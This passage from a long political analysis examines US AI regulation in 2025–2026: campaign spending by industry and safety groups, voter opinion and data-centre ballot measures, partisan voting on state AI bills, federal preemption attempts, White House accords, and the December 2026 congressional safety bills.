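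| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for the Republican, from Leading the Future, and $612,000 against her, from a safety group | Democrat |

The results followed party much more closely than the AI groups' money. Democrats won eight of the nine races. Public First's candidates lost in Alabama and won in Colorado, although the network wanted stronger safeguards in both cases.

The losses also don't prove that the money was useless, because groups often spend most on allies who are in trouble. Leading the Future spent more on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina than on any other general election candidate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she might have lost by more without the group's help. Still, the industry had hoped for better results, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

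### Safety advocates as an interest group

Groups that want stricter AI rules have donors, lobbyists and favourite candidates too. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors, including researchers at AI companies, spent $48 million on the 2026 elections. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, raised $11.7 million.

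Brendan Steinhauser's complaint that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" is therefore wrong about elections. In late October, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put spending on candidates by groups that favour rapid AI development at just over $29 million. That total leaves out nonprofits that do not disclose their donors, and it comes from a different method than the safety groups' total. But a June count that used one method for both sides also showed safety groups ahead, by nearly $28 million to $22 million.

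Much of the longer-term funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy. It has close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Philanthropic money also pays for policy fellowships. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

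Critics said that such fellows could shift officials' attention from present harms such as discrimination to speculative catastrophes, and that the licensing some safety advocates wanted would favour the largest companies. Horizon replied that its programme was nonpartisan and did not tell fellows what to recommend. Both sides may be right. Congress has few technical specialists and needs their help, but an office that gets most of its advice from people with similar worries may hear only part of the truth, a problem Sunstein calls epistemic capture.

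Some Democrats had a different complaint about Guardrails Alliance, which opposed several Democratic candidates. They feared this would help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. Donors told Curi they cared less about party than about the danger that industry money would silence candidates. One of them, the investor Jacob Eliosoff, said he began giving because he had watched cryptocurrency money influence most candidates' positions in 2024.

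As with companies, we can ask who gains from the rules these groups want. Most of the benefits would be spread widely, as in Wilson's entrepreneurial politics. But compulsory testing would also create work for professional evaluators, and rules that Anthropic can easily meet would benefit donors who own its shares. Safety advocates did criticise the company's draft bill in October as too weak, and many of them signed the November statement that called it unsafe, which suggests that the groups don't simply serve Anthropic.

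### What people tell pollsters

Large majorities of Americans want AI rules, and the parties differ little. In 2025 Gallup asked people whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development, or to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans. This is stronger evidence than Quinnipiac's finding that 91 percent wanted guardrails, because Gallup's question included the drawback of slower development.

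In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of respondents said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, with almost no difference between Democrats (51 percent) and Republicans (50 percent). In an NBC News poll from March 2026, 57 percent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

These polls show what people prefer, but not what decides their votes. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. Rogelberg reported in June that AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked only 29th. A legislator could therefore ignore the majority on AI at little risk, and Stigler's theory predicts that organised money will win in that situation. The break-in at Hugging Face and the executives' warnings came later, so AI may have ranked higher by November.

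### The vote against data centres

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that 40 went against the data centres. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory.

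A result of 40 out of 41 exaggerates national opposition, because the towns that hold such votes usually already have organised opponents. Polls still show broad opposition. In May, a Gallup survey found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

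Voters gave mostly local reasons, including concerns about electricity, water, noise and the loss of land. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility bills and pollution. These concerns have little to do with whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

Candidates concentrated on the same complaints. *The AI Election* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, found Democratic advertisements about technology in 136 federal and governors' races, after only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Most of the recent ones linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption, and a few warned about the dangers of AI. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to keep attacking the industry, so it has a reason to stress the theme's success. But campaigns usually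 test a message before they spend heavily on it, so their choice of themes is fairly good evidence of what they thought would persuade people.

In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to a sales tax exemption for data centres that could cost the state $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organiser in El Paso who said rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers". Republicans in Congress seem to have understood the anger similarly. Shortly before the election, they proposed a bill to keep households from paying for the power lines that data centres need, but it failed.

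### Did AI decide any elections?

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favour of rapid AI development. We can infer little from this about voters' views on AI without knowing what share of all House Republicans had such records. If the share was 85 percent, we would expect about 13 of any 15 to have one, whatever voters thought of AI.

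The Democrats had other advantages. Voters were unhappy about prices, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, said the election was "about costs and corruption", and that data centres stood for both because their builders got tax breaks while other customers' bills rose. If he is right, data centres gave voters an example of something they already disliked. Opposing data centres did not always win elections. In a Republican primary in Utah in June, a challenger attacked Representative Blake Moore for not opposing an enormous data centre project, but Moore won.

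A better test would compare places where companies had proposed data centres with similar places where they had not, and see whether Republicans lost more support in the first group. Even that would not separate the effect of electricity prices from the effect of dislike of the industry, because a new data centre can increase both. The evidence so far suggests that prices and resentment of favours for rich companies moved more voters than fear of a catastrophe did. The effect of worry about jobs is harder to judge, because people tell pollsters they worry about losing work to AI, but Tech Oversight does not list jobs among the main themes of the advertisements.

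Newsweek's ratings of members of Congress show a similar division. On a scale from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. The election therefore gave Democrats a clear reason to act on electricity charges and tax breaks, but a much weaker reason to require tests of frontier models.

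Anger about data centres could still affect safety policy by making the industry's support a liability for candidates. In North Carolina, Democrats ran an advertisement attacking Laurie Buckhout over her support from an AI super PAC, and she lost. If other candidates conclude that such support loses them votes, the industry's threats and rewards will have less effect on any AI bill, including those on subjects voters rarely think about.

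## Political parties and the fight over federal law

Congress has voted on too few AI bills for anyone to measure reliably how much party matters, but state legislatures have voted on many more. Research on early state AI bills finds that party made some difference, mainly to bills that restrict how businesses and public agencies use AI.

### Votes in the states before ChatGPT

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) started from a list of 181 AI bills that states considered between 2018 and 2022, 27 of which became law, in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. They found 32 final votes on such bills from 2019 to 2022, in which legislators cast more than 1,700 individual votes. They separated the bills that protect consumers, for example from discriminatory insurance prices, from the rest, which mostly promote economic development.

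On consumer protection bills, Democrats had an estimated 99.8 percent chance of voting yes, compared with 84 percent for Republicans. Conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes, even after accounting for party. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology had a clear effect.

A 16-point gap would rarely decide a vote. In a chamber split evenly between the parties, about 92 percent of members would still vote yes. But the study covers only bills that reached a final vote, and a majority party that dislikes a bill usually leaves it in committee. The estimate therefore probably understates how much party matters.

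The study also finds that AI votes became more partisan over these years, but that result is less secure. The printed formula for party unity compares how united each party was, so a vote in which every Democrat said yes and every Republican said no would score zero. This may be only a misprint, but 32 votes are too few to establish a trend either way.

States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers did not want to seem indifferent to jobs, but there are simpler explanations. The inflation figure is national, so it is the same for every state in a given year, and anything else that changed from year to year could produce the same pattern. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short.

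Researchers disagree about what the study found on party control. States where Democrats held the whole government were more likely to adopt AI laws, but the link was significant only at the 10 percent level. If party control made no difference, chance alone would produce a link this strong about one time in ten. Democratic control had no significant link with how many AI bills a state introduced. Parinandi and colleagues call the result on adoption "at least some evidence" that Democratic control helps. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) summarises the same result as showing that unified party government does not appear to explain adoption. That summary is too strong, because with only 27 laws a real effect could easily fail to reach the usual 5 percent level.

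### What makes an AI bill partisan

Jacobson and colleagues examined why some early AI bills divided the parties and others did not. They propose four triggers of partisan conflict: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who testifies, and which existing policy area the bill falls into. They followed four bill histories through hearings and votes. The Illinois history covers both a law and a later amendment.

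| Bill | Main rule | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Open to inspection the software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial | The bail industry helped write it | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Tell job applicants if AI will analyse their video interviews, and get their consent | No witnesses in the House committee | Support from both parties |
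| Illinois, 2021 | Report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Some legislators feared a burden on small businesses | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Make insurers test their systems for discrimination | Ten insurance associations against, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups for | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Six academics for, two industry witnesses against | Some Republicans in favour |

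The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators doubted that racial bias was a problem, so its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept the one on transparency. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for a wider pattern in which sponsors attach a new subject to whichever policy area divides the parties least.

Idaho's unanimous vote also involved commercial interests. The software helps judges release defendants without bail, which would take business from the companies that insure bail bonds. Their trade association was central to drafting the bill and testified for it. Interest-group pressure can therefore help produce a vote even when the parties agree, as Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists would predict.

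Four bill histories cannot show which trigger of party conflict matters most, because several usually appear together. Colorado's insurance bill raised the issue of race, threatened an established industry and had no academic witnesses, and any of these could explain the party-line vote. The histories also cover only bills that passed, and Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that party conflict may have stopped others.

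They also invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021. Only 129 offices responded, about 2 percent, and none of them were in California or Texas.

| Share who agreed | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Formal government regulation is better than softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| The risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
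| The risks of autonomous vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |

About 43 of the respondents were Democrats and 84 were Republicans. The 29-point gap on formal regulation has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, so it is probably real. The 6-point gap on ethical risks could easily be chance. These estimates assume that the offices that responded resemble the others, but legislators who already cared about AI were probably more likely to reply. With that reservation, the survey suggests that both parties worried about AI but disagreed about how strongly the government should act.

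Both studies use data from before ChatGPT made AI a national political subject. Since then, votes on deepfakes have been nearly unanimous, and both Republican and Democratic states have passed chatbot laws, which suggests that party-line voting has not spread to child safety.

### Which states write AI bills

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study for the Brookings Institution, covers the years after ChatGPT. It analysed 385 state bills to find which combinations of conditions went with many or few bills. The states that introduced many bills combined either a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, or high incomes with a Democratic governor. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both descriptions. States with Republican-leaning electorates introduced few bills,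 as did states with older populations and either low incomes or a Republican governor.

The researchers conclude that states need both money and political will to regulate. But they counted bills introduced rather than laws passed, and some legislatures introduce far more bills than others on every subject. Idaho's and Nebraska's chatbot laws show that a Republican state can pass an important AI law without introducing many AI bills.

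Laws on frontier models fit the pattern better. By June 2026, only California, New York and Illinois had such laws, and all three fit both of the combinations associated with many bills. Party may therefore matter more for laws on catastrophic risk than for laws on harm to children. Three states are weak evidence for this, and Democratic governors vetoed or weakened the strictest versions in California and New York.

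### Biden's order and its repeal

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the broadest federal AI policy yet. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations and share the results of its safety tests. SB 53 later used the same threshold. The order also covered discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and immigration.

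Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the replacement as "clearing barriers".

Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI is the best evidence that party politics drives American AI policy. The Republican platform promised the repeal before the election, Trump carried it out within hours of his inauguration, and no discovery about AI in between explains it. Many technology investors also wanted the order repealed, and some had given money to Trump, so commercial interests may have helped put the promise in the platform. But the investors could not get the repeal until Trump won.

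The repeal ended the duty to report, but the Trump administration kept the institute that Biden's administration had created in the Commerce Department to test frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to their models. The new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended national security testing, as well as removing references to diversity and misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk.

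The triggers that Jacobson and colleagues identified help explain this. Biden's order had combined tests for dangerous abilities with rules on discrimination, an issue that already divided the parties. Republicans could reject the order as a whole and later support the testing separately, as a matter of national security.

### The 99 to 1 vote on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214, with no Democrats in favour. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opponents argued that the clause would threaten children's safety online, according to K-12 Dive.

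The Senate vote exaggerates how much senators agreed. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had promoted the clause and negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn withdrew from the compromise shortly before the vote. Once it was clear the clause would fail, Cruz and its other supporters voted to remove it too. Many of them would probably have voted the other way if the result had been in doubt.

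Even so, Republicans were split. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the clause, and attorneys general from both parties had opposed it. Some objected on principle to the federal government overriding the states, while others wanted to protect their own states' laws. Tennessee, for example, had banned unauthorised AI imitations of a musician's voice, and Blackburn represents Nashville's music industry. Local industries and state officials' powers explain such open disagreement within one party better than partisanship does.

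The White House kept pushing for preemption. Congress left it out of the annual defence bill that autumn, and on December 11 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. According to Denford and colleagues, the order directs the attorney general to challenge state laws that impede American leadership in AI, and allows the government to withhold infrastructure funds from states that do not comply. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress, or make states fear losing money. Denford and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the order in effect consolidates authority over AI at the federal level. States continued to pass AI laws in 2026.

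### How preemption shrank

In June 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and two more House members from each party released the next attempt, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. It would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with similar federal rules that state attorneys general could still enforce. It would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

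Much of the draft's safety language is the same as SB 53's. Both apply their strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. So the Republican sponsors accepted definitions that a Democratic state had already adopted. The draft goes further on penalties, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

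The draft still met strong opposition. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said it would turn the current floor for state laws into a ceiling. That week ARI also launched advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

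| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Clause in the tax and spending bill | Most AI laws suspended for ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits and possible loss of federal money | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | House draft | Laws on developing models overridden for three years | Revised |
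| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Frontier safety laws overridden | Revised |
| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act and two other bills | Stronger state laws remain | Not passed |

Almost every version of preemption was weaker than the last, even though the president, much of the industry and a Republican majority in Congress wanted it. This is a serious problem for the simplest partisan and interest-group accounts. One explanation is that preemption would take away things people already have. Governors, attorneys general and state legislators of both parties would lose power, and parents would lose laws they had campaigned for. Section 230 became hard to change for a similar reason.

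The summer's break-ins probably strengthened the resistance. On September 16 ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, cited them in a letter to Senate leaders. The groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that left states free to go further. The December bills would largely meet these requests. The letter did not necessarily cause the change, because Democrats had won the election in the meantime and Amodei had himself called for a federal minimum.

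### The Senate talks

In early September the Senate seemed closer to a law than the House did. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disputes over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns.

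By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz, who chairs the committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat negotiating with him, said the committee would not act before the election, as Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was frustrated.

The approaching election gave Democrats a reason to wait. As a hypothetical example, suppose a senator values the current bill at 40 points and a stronger one at 100, and thinks a Democratic majority would have a 50 percent chance of enacting the stronger bill next year. Waiting is then worth 50 points on average, so the senator should refuse the weaker bill unless a year without any law would do more than 10 points of harm. Hashim and Irwin (2026) describe a real version of this problem in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. In October Democrats increasingly expected to win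 both chambers, and some feared that Republicans would push through their own bill before the new Congress met. Party competition can therefore delay a law that both parties say they want. But Cantwell may simply have thought the bill too weak, in which case the objection would have come in any year.

Also on September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Cruz blocked it by objecting, according to Warner's office. Warner expected Congress to be away until after the election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

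Republican Senator Cruz's blocking of a Democrat's bill is weak evidence that partisanship drives AI safety policy. He was negotiating a different bill with another Democrat, and as a committee chair he had an obvious reason to stop a rival bill that would bypass that work. His objection also does not show how other Republicans would have voted.

Republicans in the House were divided too. Speaker Mike Johnson wanted companies to police themselves, but in October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue". Saxena notes that one of the bills cleared by committee that summer would require incident reports and outside audits. House committees thus approved stricter rules than the Speaker was willing to bring to a vote.

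### What the White House requires

Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies on September 29 and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", and Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

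The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to Biden's White House in July 2023 and that eight more, including Nvidia, joined in September. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists internal and external testing before release among these commitments. Of the six companies that signed Trump's accord, all but xAI had signed Biden's commitments. Presidents from opposite parties thus chose the same approach. Both needed something they could announce quickly without Congress, and the companies preferred promises to laws.

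The same day, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The order matters less for safety than its title suggests, but the definition could matter later if Congress used it to decide which systems a law covers.

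On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with companies and public groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Legal force |
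|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the Commerce Department's AI center | Access to models for testing before release | Voluntary |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days' government access before other trusted partners | Voluntary |
| Executive order of September 2026 | Nothing | Binds federal agencies only |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight | Voluntary |
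| The Force's deadline | External auditors by December 31 | No clear legal penalty for missing it |

The administration's requests became more demanding during 2026. In May it got Google, Microsoft and xAI to agree to let the government test models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). By the end of the year it was setting deadlines for outside audits. On his first day in office, the same president had repealed a requirement to share test results, so a change of party control cannot explain the move back towards testing. New evidence explains it better, because Mythos and the summer's break-ins came between the repeal and the later measures.

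Party may still explain why these measures remained voluntary. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, most Republican legislators preferred softer oversight or self-regulation to formal rules, and the White House took the same approach each time. The companies also preferred this approach, so it is not evidence for one of the two accounts over the other. As with the June order, companies that depend on the government's goodwill may treat the December deadline as compulsory even if no law makes it so.

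### The December bills

Supporters of stricter rules moved quickly after the election. On November 19, sixteen days later, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of a broad AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By December 4, the outline had become a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act.

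Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI and MONITOR the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills in Congress to date. SAFE AI, MONITOR and a third bill, FRONTIER, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest by requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

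They also say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The two may be similar in practice, but the June order ruled out compulsory licensing. A developer that now waits for the government's approval does so by agreement or under pressure, whereas under MONITOR it would break the law by releasing the model without a licence. The licensing requirement would also last beyond this presidency, because a later president could not remove it on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rule.

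Under the partisan account, a Democratic victory should lead to stricter proposals, and the timing fits. But the election does not explain why a Utah Republican helped write one of them, or why a Republican and a Democrat backed the FRONTIER Act from the start. Some of the ideas also predate the election, including government testing, which Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed. The election seems to have made stricter versions worth writing, because their sponsors would soon have more influence over which bills reach a vote.

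These bills are unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, but would have detailed texts ready if another incident occurred. In the next Congress, Democrats will control the calendar in both chambers, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Any law on frontier models in the next two years will therefore need Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature.
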